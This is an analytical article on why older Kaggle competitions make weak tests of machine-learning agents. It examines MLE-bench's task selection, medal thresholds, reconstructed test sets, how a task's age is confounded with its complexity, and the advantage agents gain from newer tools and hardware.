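# Why older Kaggle competitions are weak tests of machine-learning agents

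## How Kaggle competitions are turned into tests for AI agents

Kaggle is a website that hosts public competitions in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn to make predictions from examples. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). Thousands of its competitions have ended, and the site keeps their descriptions, final rankings and much of their data online.

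Researchers now use this archive to test AI agents. An agent is a language model with software that lets it write code, run it, read the results and try again without human help. Researchers give the agent a finished competition, score its predictions, and look up where that score would have ranked among the people who entered at the time. Because the human ranking already exists, they don't have to recruit and pay experts for a comparison. But the ranking only compares the agent with people who competed in a particular year, which matters most for older competitions (those that ended between 2014 and 2017).

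### What happens in a competition

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Kaggle staff, defines an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. On Kaggle, the organiser supplies a training set, which includes the right answers (labels), and a test set, which does not. In Dogs vs. Cats Redux, for example, entrants received 25,000 photographs marked as dog or cat and had to classify another 12,500. The organiser also chooses a metric, the formula that turns a file of predictions into a score.

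*The Kaggle Book*, by Banachewicz and Massaron, describes a competition from the entrant's side. A team accepts the rules, downloads the data, builds a model and submits predictions, up to a daily limit. Kaggle soon scores each submission on part of the test set and shows the team's provisional rank on the public leaderboard. Before the deadline, each team picks its final solutions, usually two. Kaggle then reveals the private leaderboard, which gives the final ranking based on test data on which entrants received no scores during the contest. Many participants afterwards publish their strategies and code on the competition's forum.

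The split into public and private scores guards against overfitting, which here means tuning a model to the quirks of the data behind the public leaderboard. In the M5 Forecasting competition, for example, entrants predicted daily sales at Walmart. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen in earlier Junes, and they fell down the private leaderboard when sales did not rise as expected. M5 was an extreme case. Bönisch and Losaria found an average gap of only 5–10% between public and private scores, and Sculley and colleagues cite earlier research in which public rank predicted private rank very well. Final rankings are therefore a reasonable record of who did best in a competition, although luck strongly affected a few of them.

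Kaggle has mostly moved from upload competitions, in which entrants run their own code and send in a file of predictions, to code competitions, in which Kaggle runs the entrants' program on hidden data. *Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) reports that the competitions that counted for medals included 26 upload and no code competitions in 2016, and 3 upload and 24 code competitions in 2024. Older competitions are therefore usually upload competitions, which are easy to copy because the benchmark's designer needs only the data, the metric and a way to read a table of predictions.

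### The medal rule

Kaggle awards gold, silver and bronze medals by position on the private leaderboard. The cut-offs depend on the number of teams.

| Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 40% |
| 100–249 | Top 10 | Top 20% | Top 40% |
| 250–999 | Top 10 + 0.2% | Top 50 | Top 100 |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10 + 0.2% | Top 5% | Top 10% |

"Top 10 + 0.2%" means ten gold medals plus one for every 500 teams. In a competition with 1,500 teams, the top 13 win gold, those ranked 14th to 75th win silver, and those ranked 76th to 150th win bronze. The bronze medal threshold is the lowest score that earned bronze on the original private leaderboard, which in this example is the 150th team's score.

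*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) says that the sliding cut-offs should make a given medal reflect a similar level of achievement in every competition. This is only roughly true. Finishing 100th earns bronze both in a field of 250, where it is in the top 40%, and in a field of 999, where it is in the top 10%. The cut-offs also don't adjust for the strength of the field, which affects how hard a medal is to win.

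Some Kaggle competitions award no medals. Benchmark designers often apply the medal rule to them anyway, as Chan and colleagues do, and as *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) does for a set of 81 tasks. Such a medal is hypothetical, since the agent did not enter the competition and no human entrant received a medal either. Entrants may also have been more relaxed. Banachewicz and Massaron describe Playground competitions, the category of the original Dogs vs. Cats, as places to learn without the pressure of a full contest, although they add that the rivalry can become quite heated.

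### How OpenAI built MLE-bench

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions for machine-learning engineering: preparing data, training models and running experiments. Chan and colleagues started from the 5,673 finished competitions in Meta Kaggle, Kaggle's public archive of its own records. They dropped the Community competitions, which outside users organise and Kaggle vets less strictly, and this left 586. At least two engineers screened each competition that entered the final set. They kept a competition only if it met conditions such as these:

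- A medal requires skills that matter in present-day machine learning.
- The description is complete enough for someone to solve the task without reading the forum.
- The designers can compute the metric on their own machine.
- The competition has finished.
- People do not use the dataset widely outside Kaggle, which rules out standard teaching sets such as the handwritten digits of MNIST.
- The training and test data come from the same distribution, so that a new split of the training data is a fair substitute for the original test.

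The team chose 75 competitions for the benchmark and another seven for developers to practise on. For each one, they stored the description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the private leaderboard taken between May and August 2024.

#### Reconstructed test sets

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set by removing labelled examples from the public training data. They hid the labels from the agent and used them for grading. They usually held out 10% of the training data. In the New York City taxi fare competition, that would have been about 5.5 million rides, so they held out 9,914, the size of the original test set. For small datasets they sometimes held out more, such as 20% of the 144 scanned pages in Denoising Dirty Documents. A few organisers had released the real test labels, and for those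 competitions Chan and colleagues used the original test set.

A reconstructed test set leaves the agent with less training data than the human entrants had, which makes the task slightly harder. The test set is often smaller too. Leaf Classification had 990 training images and 594 test images; a 10% split of the training images leaves 891 for training and 99 for testing. With fewer test images, a few unusual leaves can more easily move a score across a medal threshold.

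Chan and colleagues checked whether the new test sets matched the old ones by scoring each competition's example submission on both. This is a weak check by itself, because an example submission can be a mere placeholder. In a competition on molecular properties, for example, the rows of the example submission shown in the description all predict zero. Similar scores for such a file suggest that the two sets have similar labels, but they are little evidence that the hard cases are equally hard. The researchers also report that gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard, which is better evidence. They expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average", which is a fair claim for the 75 tasks together but a weaker one for any single task. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they concede that comparisons with the human baselines are "not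 apples-to-apples".

New splits can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to sampling. Files that come with training examples may contain the answers, and they can remain when those examples are moved into the test set. In April 2026 the *MLE-bench* code repository listed three competitions in which files supplied with the test data leaked labels or made a perfect or nearly perfect score trivial. In a fourth, on speech recognition, the preparation script did not keep the speakers in the test set separate from those in the training data. OpenAI had postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating scores that developers had already submitted.

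#### Running and grading an agent

Each attempt lasts at most 24 hours. The standard machine has 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU. The agent reads the competition's description, explores the data, writes and runs its code, and saves a file of predictions in a set folder. A local program then grades the predictions without submitting anything to Kaggle, using the competition's metric, which the designers reimplemented from the description.

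Human entrants had weeks or months and could often make up to five scored submissions a day. The agent can check its file's format without limit but never learns its test score, so it has to measure its progress on training data it has held back, as careful human entrants also do. These differences mostly make the task harder for the agent, so easier conditions alone don't explain a medal.

The rules require the agent to train a model that makes the predictions; it may not fill in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. To enforce these rules, the designers supply a tool that searches the agent's logs for violations and another that compares its code with the 50 leading public notebooks for the competition. They disqualify an attempt whose similarity to any notebook exceeds 60%. This comparison finds copied code easily, but the designers acknowledge that borrowed ideas are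 much harder to detect.

Scores on MLE-bench depend not only on the model but also on the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its code and organises its attempts. Chan and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in three scaffolds. AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, keeps many candidate solutions in a tree, extends them, and keeps asking the model for improvements until it reaches its limit on time or attempts. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds, and both tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

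#### From scores to a medal rate

The grading program compares the agent's score with the stored private leaderboard and awards the medal that the score would have won at the time. The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. An attempt that produces no valid file counts as a failure. The same agent can do well on one attempt and fail on the next, so OpenAI asks developers to run each of the 75 competitions at least three times, for a total of at least 225 attempts.

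Developers sometimes report a more generous figure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts earns a medal. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them win medals, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that all *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are failures. Suppose that two of eight attempts win a medal. The medal rate for that competition is 25%, but pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all competitions. For o1-preview, the strongest model in the original experiments, the medal rate with AIDE was 16.9% and pass@8 was 34.1%. Anyone who compares two agents has to make sure that both numbers are of the same kind.

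### Complexity levels and the Lite benchmark

Chan and colleagues rated each competition's complexity by how long they thought an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time spent training models.

| Complexity level | Estimated working time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | More than 10 hours | 15 |

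The engineer in this definition has today's libraries and knowledge. A competition that occupied strong teams for months can still be Low if a modern engineer could produce a sensible solution in an afternoon. The designers chose a present-day engineer because they expected progress in algorithms to make older competitions easier, and they say they may have to revise the labels as methods improve. Reading results level by level corrects for a competition's age, but the medal thresholds are still those set by the original entrants. A sensible solution also doesn't have to be good enough for a medal, so a Low task can still have a high bronze threshold.

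The 22 Low competitions also form a smaller benchmark, MLE-bench Lite. One attempt at each of the full set's 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time in total, and the data take up 3.3 terabytes, compared with 158 gigabytes for Lite. OpenAI recommends Lite to developers who cannot afford to run the full set, but a Lite score covers only the tasks that an engineer today would finish fastest.

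### The assumption behind the comparison

A medal rate is persuasive because people know what a Kaggle medal is. Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five gold medals to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank, and that o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. They caution that some of the competitions awarded no medals, that the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and that agents often have newer technology than the entrants had.

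For an older competition, the comparison also assumes that beating the entrants of 2015 shows the same skill today as it did then. In favour of this assumption, the threshold is a fixed score on a fixed metric, so an agent that reaches it has made predictions about as accurate as a medallist's, apart from the changes to the test set. But the skill needed to reach that accuracy may have changed since 2015.

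Yao's study gives some reason not to assume that a medal's meaning is permanent, although it concerns people rather than agents. It covers 444,698 entries in competitions from 2018 to 2025. In the years before ChatGPT, a person with one medal less than a year old finished about 10 to 12 percentile points higher than a person with none. Medals older than a year predicted very little. Yao does not settle on a cause. The holders' skill or effort may fade, or the tools and tasks may change. Only the latter would bear on benchmarks, and an agent that passes an old threshold today differs from a person who passed it years ago, so the study cannot show that old thresholds have lost their value.

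The assumption can fail in three ways. First, later tools may do work that once took skill. Bönisch and Losaria found that XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, dominated competition code from 2015 to 2017, before entrants turned to newer libraries and neural networks. Second, the model may have already been exposed to the competition, its data or its published solutions. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets, though Chan and colleagues found no sign that this kind of familiarity raised GPT-4o's scores. Third, scores may reach a ceiling. An agent that far exceeds the gold threshold earns the same credit as one that barely reaches bronze, and by February 2026 the leading entry on the MLE-bench leaderboard already had a medal rate of 78%.

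## Checking how old the tasks are and whether age explains their difficulty

Anyone who builds or judges a benchmark from Kaggle's archive should first find out when each competition ended. *AutoMind* (2025), a paper about a data-science agent, notes that most MLE-bench tasks predate 2023 and that several date from 2018 or earlier. That description is too rough to establish exactly how many tasks are old, or whether the old ones are also the easy ones.

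### Finding the end dates

The date to record is the final submission deadline, because it limits which tools entrants could have used and fixes the scores that set the medal thresholds. Kaggle competition pages usually show several dates. Predicting Molecular Properties, for example, closed to new entrants on August 21, 2019, but accepted submissions until August 28.

For a whole benchmark, Meta Kaggle is quicker. Its competitions table lists each competition's deadline and short name, such as "leaf-classification". MLE-bench uses the same short names, so a designer can match the two lists. This also helps with competitions no longer available on the site. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), two of the oldest MLE-bench tasks, Detecting Insults and a 2013 competition on whale calls, have closed permanently, and their official downloads are gone.

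*ScienceFlow* (2026), a Huawei team's paper about an agent of the same name, gives a year for 66 of the 75 tasks. Spot checks suggest that these are the years the competitions ended. The contest-results website clist.by dates the Cassava Leaf Disease competition to February 2021 and PetFinder's Pawpularity Contest to January 2022. Both opened the year before, and *ScienceFlow* lists them under 2021 and 2022. The year it gives for Billion Word Imputation, 2014, may be the year that competition opened, but the task belongs in the 2014–2017 group either way.

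The table below sorts the tasks by these years and by MLE-bench's complexity levels.

| Complexity level | Before 2014 | 2014–2017 | 2018–2021 | 2022 on | No year listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 38 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 5 | 9 | 39 | 13 | 9 | 75 |

The nine tasks without a year include LMSYS Chatbot Arena and TensorFlow 2.0 Question Answering. All nine ended in 2018 or later, so they can only add to the two later periods.

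Only nine of the 75 tasks, or 12%, are older competitions:

- 2014: Billion Word Imputation
- 2015: Random Acts of Pizza and Denoising Dirty Documents
- 2017: Leaf Classification, Dogs vs. Cats Redux, Spooky Author Identification, Cdiscount's image-classification competition, and the English and Russian text-normalisation challenges

Another five tasks ended in 2012 or 2013. In total, 14 tasks ended before 2018, including ten of the 22 Low tasks, four of the 38 Medium tasks and none of the High tasks, which start in 2019. A developer who runs only MLE-bench Lite is therefore using a much older benchmark, in which 45% of the tasks ended before 2018, compared with 19% of the full set.

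The choice of cutoff also matters. At least seven more tasks ended in 2018, so moving the cutoff by one year would nearly double the number of older competitions.

### Why age and difficulty are hard to separate

In 2024 Chan and colleagues plotted each model's medal rate on each competition against the date the competition ended. The models won medals on competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled on later ones. Chan and colleagues describe the later competitions as "often more challenging", so the plot alone cannot show that age explains the difference in medal rates.

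The medal rate also varied with complexity. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won a medal in 34.3% of attempts on Low tasks, 8.8% on Medium tasks and 10.0% on High tasks. GPT-4o's rates were 19.0%, 3.2% and 5.6%. The difference between Medium and High is within the margin of error for o1-preview, so the clear gap in 2024 was between Low tasks and the rest.

Because so many early tasks are Low, age and complexity are confounded: they vary together, and a simple comparison of old and new tasks mixes their effects. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that only the complexity level affects the medal rate. The expected rate for a group of tasks is then

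expected rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of Low, Medium and High tasks in the group, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the agent's medal rates at those levels. The nine older competitions consist of seven Low and two Medium tasks. With o1-preview's rates, the result is (7 × 34.3 + 2 × 8.8) / 9, or 28.6%. Of the six tasks that the Huawei team dates to 2023 or 2024, one is Medium and five are High, which gives 9.8%. Complexity alone would thus produce almost a threefold difference between the two groups, even if age had no effect at all.

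Early tasks also tend to have less data. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Kaggle tasks for training and testing agents, lists the size of each dataset. The ten Low tasks from before 2018 each take up less than 1 GB, and Spooky Author Identification takes up 1.9 MB. The High tasks on the list range from 2.7 GB to 206 GB. An agent can train a model on a small dataset in minutes, so it can try many ideas within its 24 hours. But some early tasks have large datasets, such as Cdiscount's 78 GB of product photographs.

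### Comparing tasks of the same level

A fairer test compares old and new tasks within one complexity level. *ScienceFlow* allows this because it reports whether Huawei's agent won a medal in at least one of three attempts at each task. The table groups those results by year. Its last row applies the formula above to the agent's success rates at the three levels (82%, 76% and 47%).

| Complexity level | Before 2018 | 2018–2021 | 2022 on | No year listed |
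|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 8 of 11 | 0 of 1 | – |
| Medium | 3 of 4 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| High | – | 6 of 8 | 1 of 7 | – |
| All | 13 of 14 (93%) | 31 of 39 (79%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Expected from complexity alone | 80% | 72% | 61% | 76% |

Complexity alone predicts a fall from 80% to 61% between the earliest and latest tasks. The actual fall was from 93% to 31%, so the end date adds information beyond the complexity level.

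Much of the extra fall comes from recent High tasks. The agent won medals on six of the eight High tasks from 2018 to 2021 but on only one of the seven from 2022 on. If the date made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among Low tasks, all four failures were on competitions from 2018 or later, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The agent did no better on early Medium tasks than on later ones, though only four Medium tasks ended before 2018. These are small samples from one agent, and the probabilities are for patterns already visible in the table, so they are suggestive at best.

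*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that a second agent, tested on MLE-bench Lite, won no medal on Dog Breed Identification (2018) or on a 2021 competition about catheters in chest X-rays. Huawei's agent also failed on both, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves rather than their age.

The complexity levels describe the work a task takes today, so they already include part of the effect of age. Comparing older and newer tasks within a level therefore shows only whether age matters beyond what the levels capture. To measure the whole effect, someone would have to rate how hard each task was for engineers when its competition ran.

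The High level also has no upper limit, so a task in it may take 12 hours or 200. The High tasks from 2022 on may be longer than the earlier ones.

Reconstructed test sets are another possible cause of easy medals. *KompeteAI* (2025) reports that agents had higher medal rates on the Lite tasks under MLE-bench's grading than with official submissions to Kaggle. Some early tasks have very small test sets. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) counts 29 images for Denoising Dirty Documents and 64 recordings for MLSP 2013 Birds, a competition on identifying bird species by sound. A medal on such a task may be partly due to the new split as well as the competition's age.

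*KompeteAI* also found that no agent won a medal on a set of recent competitions. But those competitions had large prizes and strong participation, so this result has the same confound as the plot from 2024.

### Evidence from MLE-Dojo

Medals only show whether an agent reached the top of the field. Qiang and colleagues used a finer measure, the HumanRank score, which is the share of the human leaderboard that an agent beats. For an agent that would have placed at position *p* among *N* submissions, the score is

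s = 1 − p/N.

An agent in 100th place out of 1,000 scores 0.90. The researchers average the agent's scores on the public and private leaderboards. They tested eight language models, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 tasks and kept the better of two runs for each. They ranked the tasks by the models' average score.

The ten Low tasks from before 2018 are spread over almost the whole length of this ranking. If early tasks were generally easy, they should be near the top.

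| Task | Year | Average HumanRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting Insults | 2012 | 0.995 |
| Dogs vs. Cats Redux | 2017 | 0.705 |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 2015 | 0.506 |
| Whale calls (ICML 2013) | 2013 | 0.423 |
| Spooky Author Identification | 2017 | 0.405 |
| Leaf Classification | 2017 | 0.325 |
| Text normalisation, English | 2017 | 0.316 |
| Denoising Dirty Documents | 2015 | 0.205 |
| MLSP 2013 Birds | 2013 | 0.154 |
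| Text normalisation, Russian | 2017 | 0.098 |

These ten scores average 0.41, while the 11 Low tasks in the ranking that ended in 2018 or later average 0.46. Within this level, the models of 2025 did slightly worse against entrants in early competitions than against those in later ones. The two text-normalisation challenges ended in the same year and set the same kind of task, converting written text into the words a person would say aloud. The models beat about 32% of the field in English and 10% in Russian, a difference that age cannot explain.

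Some recent tasks were easy for the models. The models averaged 0.809 on a competition about detecting text written by language models, the third-highest score in the ranking. On a December 2021 competition from Kaggle's Tabular Playground series, they averaged 1.000, which is possible only if all eight outscored every human entrant. Eight models of such different ability probably did not all do this through skill. More likely, the new test set is easier than the original, or something else about the task makes high scores easy to reach. Qiang and colleagues warn that dataset splits may bias the ranking, and they advise readers to treat it as a reference, not a definitive measure.

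The HumanRank score also depends on who entered. It counts casual entrants and serious teams alike, so an agent can score higher on an equally hard task because its entrants were weaker. The score also measures something different from a medal. A bronze medal in a competition with at least 1,000 teams requires a score of about 0.90, far above the models' average on most of these tasks.

Results have also changed quickly as agents have improved. Some early tasks were still hard for the models of 2025, which scored low on them. By August 2026, Huawei's agent had won a medal on all ten tasks in the table, including the three with the lowest scores, and the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* had won gold on Denoising Dirty Documents.

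### What a task's age predicts

Across MLE-bench, competitions that ended earlier tend to have a Low complexity level, a small dataset and a good chance of a medal. Among tasks of the same complexity level, the evidence that agents do better on older ones is weaker. It is clearest when competitions from 2018 to 2021 are compared with those from 2022 on, but that comparison leaves out the older competitions from before 2018. The 14 tasks from before 2018 also can't represent early Kaggle competitions in general, because there are too few of them and OpenAI's engineers kept only tasks they considered relevant to present-day machine learning.

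A single task's date is a poor guide to its difficulty. Dropping every task from before 2018 would have removed Russian text normalisation, on which the 2025 models beat only a tenth of competitors, and kept the 2021 playground task on which all of those models beat every competitor. An early date is better treated as a reason to examine a task more closely. Designers can make this easier by publishing each task's end date, complexity level and test-set size beside its result, so that readers can compare similar tasks.

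## Listing the tools that the original competitors did not have

An agent attempting a 2015 competition today can install software that did not exist then. To find out how much this could help, a benchmark designer can list the tools an agent is likely to use and compare their release dates with the competition's deadline. The gap depends on the kind of data. For tables of numbers, entrants in 2015 already had early versions of the tools agents use now. For text, the most important tools arrived in 2018 or later, after the older competitions had closed.

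### Dating the tools

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Automated machine-learning libraries choose, tune and combine models with little user input. TabPFN is a neural network trained on many artificial tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training.

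The table below shows whether these and other tools were available to entrants in four MLE-bench competitions. "New" means the tool had been public for less than six months at the deadline, so many entrants had probably not learned to use it.

| Tool | Use | Public from | Detecting Insults (Sept 2012) | Random Acts of Pizza (June 2015) | Dogs vs. Cats Redux (March 2017) | Spooky Author (Dec 2017) |
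|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCAF, OverFeat | Pretrained image networks | 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keras | Building neural networks | March 2015 | No | New | Yes | Yes |
| Auto-sklearn | Automated machine learning | Late 2015 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | Late 2016 | No | No | New | Yes |
| PyTorch | Building neural networks | January 2017 | No | No | New | Yes |
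| CatBoost | Boosted trees | July 2017 | No | No | No | New |
| BERT | Pretrained language model | October 2018 | No | No | No | No |
| timm | Library of pretrained image networks | 2019 | No | No | No | No |
| AutoGluon | Automated machine learning | 2020 | No | No | No | No |
| TabPFN | Pretrained model for tables | 2022 | No | No | No | No |

These are the dates on which the code or the trained model became public, because the date of a paper can mislead. *XGBoost* (2016), the paper that describes the library, appeared in March 2016, but Kaggle entrants were already using the library in 2015. Of the 29 winning solutions that the paper counts on Kaggle's blog during 2015, 17 used XGBoost, and eight of those used nothing else to train their models.

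Using XGBoost gives an agent little advantage over the entrants of 2015. At that year's KDD Cup, a data-mining contest outside Kaggle, every team in the top ten also used it. The winning teams reported that combining several models beat a well-configured XGBoost by only a small amount.

A designer should also read each competition's rules, because they may have restricted tools that existed at the time. The 2019 competition Predicting Molecular Properties, for example, required entrants to disclose any pretrained model a week before the final deadline.

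### How transfer learning works

Most of the later tools for images and text depend on transfer learning, which means starting from a network already trained on other data. For images, that data is usually ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network that has learned to sort these photographs has also learned to detect edges, textures, fur and eyes, which helps with many other tasks.

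Rosebrock, in *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, gives a simple recipe. He takes ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and removes the last part, which chooses among the 1,000 categories. For each new photograph, the shortened network produces a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. He then trains a standard classifier, logistic regression, on those lists. For a photograph *x*, the classifier's probability that it shows a dog is

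p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · f(x) + b))),

where f(x) is the list of features, w is a list of 2,048 weights and b is a single number. The network itself stays fixed, so training only has to find 2,049 numbers. Without a pretrained network, an entrant would have to design f by hand or train a whole network on the competition's own photographs. A more thorough method, fine-tuning, replaces the last layer and then continues to train the rest of the network on the new task.

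The gain can be large. In *Approaches and solutions*, a discussion of an image competition on DrivenData, one entrant reported scoring 0.9205 with features from OverFeat and 0.7686 with hand-made features. The entrant called the hand-made features "really questionable", so a specialist might have narrowed the gap.

Transfer learning for images is older than most of these competitions. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) tested OverFeat's features with a simple linear classifier on a range of image-classification tasks and beat highly tuned specialist systems on all of them. The basic method was therefore already public when people entered competitions in 2015 or 2017, and an agent's advantage over them comes from better networks and more convenient libraries.

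Text followed later. Entrants in 2017 could download pretrained word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of its sentence. BERT, which Google published in October 2018, represents each word in its context, after training on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. A few lines of code now load such a model, add an output layer and fine-tune it on a competition's examples. (A pretrained model may also have seen the test data during its own training, which would be contamination.)

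### An image task: Dogs vs. Cats Redux

When Kaggle launched the original Dogs vs. Cats competition in 2013, it said on the competition page that published methods could score above 80% accuracy. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014), Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, using OverFeat, which he had written during his PhD. The runner-up seems to have used DeCAF, a feature extractor from Berkeley.

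Rosebrock's recipe reached 98.89% after 22 minutes and 48 seconds of feature extraction and 36 seconds of classifier training. He compares this to second place in the original contest, but admits the comparison is not entirely fair because he tested on a quarter of the training photographs instead of Kaggle's test set. The example still shows how later packaging reduced the work required. Sermanet had to write his own library, whereas Rosebrock loaded a finished network and followed roughly the approach of the 2014 runner-up.

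Dogs vs. Cats Redux, the version in MLE-bench, reused the task in 2016–2017, when these methods were already common. The fourth-place entrant spent almost no time on preprocessing and combined several pretrained networks, including VGG16, Inception V3 and Xception, according to a Japanese summary, *犬と猫を見分けるコンペティションの受賞者モデル* (2017). In *Cats&Dogs Redux*, a thread on the fast.ai teaching organisation's forum, one participant called it "genuinely a very easy dataset" for anyone who starts with an ImageNet model.

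A medal was still hard to win, because Redux scores probabilities with log loss. If *y* is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and *p* is the predicted probability of a dog, the score over *n* photographs is

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

A lower score is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. A photograph adds 6.9 to the sum if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, but only 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. Entrants with nearly perfect accuracy still had to decide how confident their predictions should be.

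The next table compares two solutions with the thresholds in *MLZero* (2025), a paper about an automated machine-learning system. The human entrant described the result in *Dogs vs Cats*, another fast.ai thread. The agent's score comes from *Why Solve It Twice?*

| Result on Dogs vs. Cats Redux | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Gold threshold | 0.0388 |
| Silver threshold | 0.0504 |
| Human entrant, 67th place, 2017 | 0.0505 |
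| Agent, 2026 | 0.0551 |
| Bronze threshold | 0.0613 |
| Median entrant | 0.1222 |

The human entrant worked on the task for about two weeks with Keras and two other libraries. The agent had 12 hours and nine more years of published networks, and did slightly worse. The difference is too small to mean much, because the reconstructed test set has only about 2,500 photographs and two confident mistakes of the kind above would add 0.0055 to the score, more than the gap between the two scores. Still, this comparison shows no sign that later tools made a medal automatic, and by 2017 the entrants already had the most important tool.

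### A text task: Detecting Insults

In Detecting Insults, a 2012 competition, entrants had to identify insulting online comments. The metric was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen insult a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The sixth-placed entrant, a developer of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explained the leading methods, which were already short, in *Recap of my first Kaggle Competition* (2012). The entrant's best single model counted words and sequences of up to five characters, added features such as the number of swear words, kept the most informative features and applied logistic regression. It took seven lines of scikit-learn code, plus about 30 for the extra features. The fourth-placed entrant used character sequences alone, and the winner, Vivek Sharma, preferred a support vector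 machine, another linear classifier. A longer pipeline with spelling correction and grammatical features did much worse.

These models learn only from the words and spellings in a few thousand training comments. A pretrained language model also has information about words that don't appear in those comments, and about how context changes a word's meaning. In 2026 the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* scored 0.953, apparently a very large improvement on Sharma's winning 0.842.

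Much of it may come from a change of test set. The sixth-placed entrant recalled that scores fell from about 0.91 on the public leaderboard to about 0.83 in the final evaluation, which used different comments. The medal thresholds clearly come from the final evaluation, since *MLZero* puts gold at 0.8332, just above the sixth-placed entrant's 0.8299. Chan and colleagues list 2,235 comments in the original test set, but *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* counts 2,647 in the test set that MLE-bench supplies. The benchmark most likely uses the earlier, easier test set with thresholds from the later, harder one.

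If so, the fair comparison is between 0.95 and 0.91. The gap was similar in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest. The entrant's cross-validation results were close to the 0.91 on the public leaderboard, and the agent's final result was 0.9525. Later tools and the agent's own work may therefore have added about 0.04. A 2012 model that scored 0.91 would also pass the gold threshold easily, so a gold medal on this task is not evidence of an advantage from newer tools, or of much skill. *MLE-World* (2026) also counts only 50 teams, so 20th place is enough for bronze.

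Spooky Author Identification had a larger field of 1,242 teams, who had to identify which of three horror writers wrote a passage. Its metric is three-class log loss. BERT appeared ten months after the deadline, so agents have a clear advantage in tools. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* scored 0.221, between the silver threshold of 0.270 and the gold threshold of 0.165. Even with years of newer language models available, it would not have finished among the top 12 teams of 2017.

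### Faster hardware

Newer hardware is a separate advantage, because it lets an agent run the same methods faster and try more of them. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* describes running its system, Agent K, on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. The paper calls this modest hardware, but Nvidia only released the V100 in 2017, so entrants in 2015 could not have bought one.

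Software also makes better use of GPUs than it used to. *XGBoost* (2018) describes a version of the library that builds its trees and makes its predictions entirely on the GPU, using the same commands as before. A designer who marks XGBoost as available in 2015 should note that a current copy can be much faster than the one entrants used.

Chan and colleagues tested whether hardware affected medals by running GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold on three machines. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with the standard A10, and 10.2% with two A10s, differences within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the machine with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one. The result probably reflects GPT-4o's behavior more than the value of better hardware in general. An agent that plans its computing time well could gain more from a faster machine.

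### What benchmark designers concede

Chan and colleagues concede that agents have newer tools, and they allow for this by rating complexity by today's standards, but they leave the medal thresholds unchanged. They also chose tasks for their relevance to current machine learning, which may have made the problem worse because current tools are likely to work well on such tasks.

The Agent K paper lists the use of recent technology first among its limitations. Its example is MaxViT, a pretrained image network from September 2022, which the agent can use in a competition that ended years earlier.

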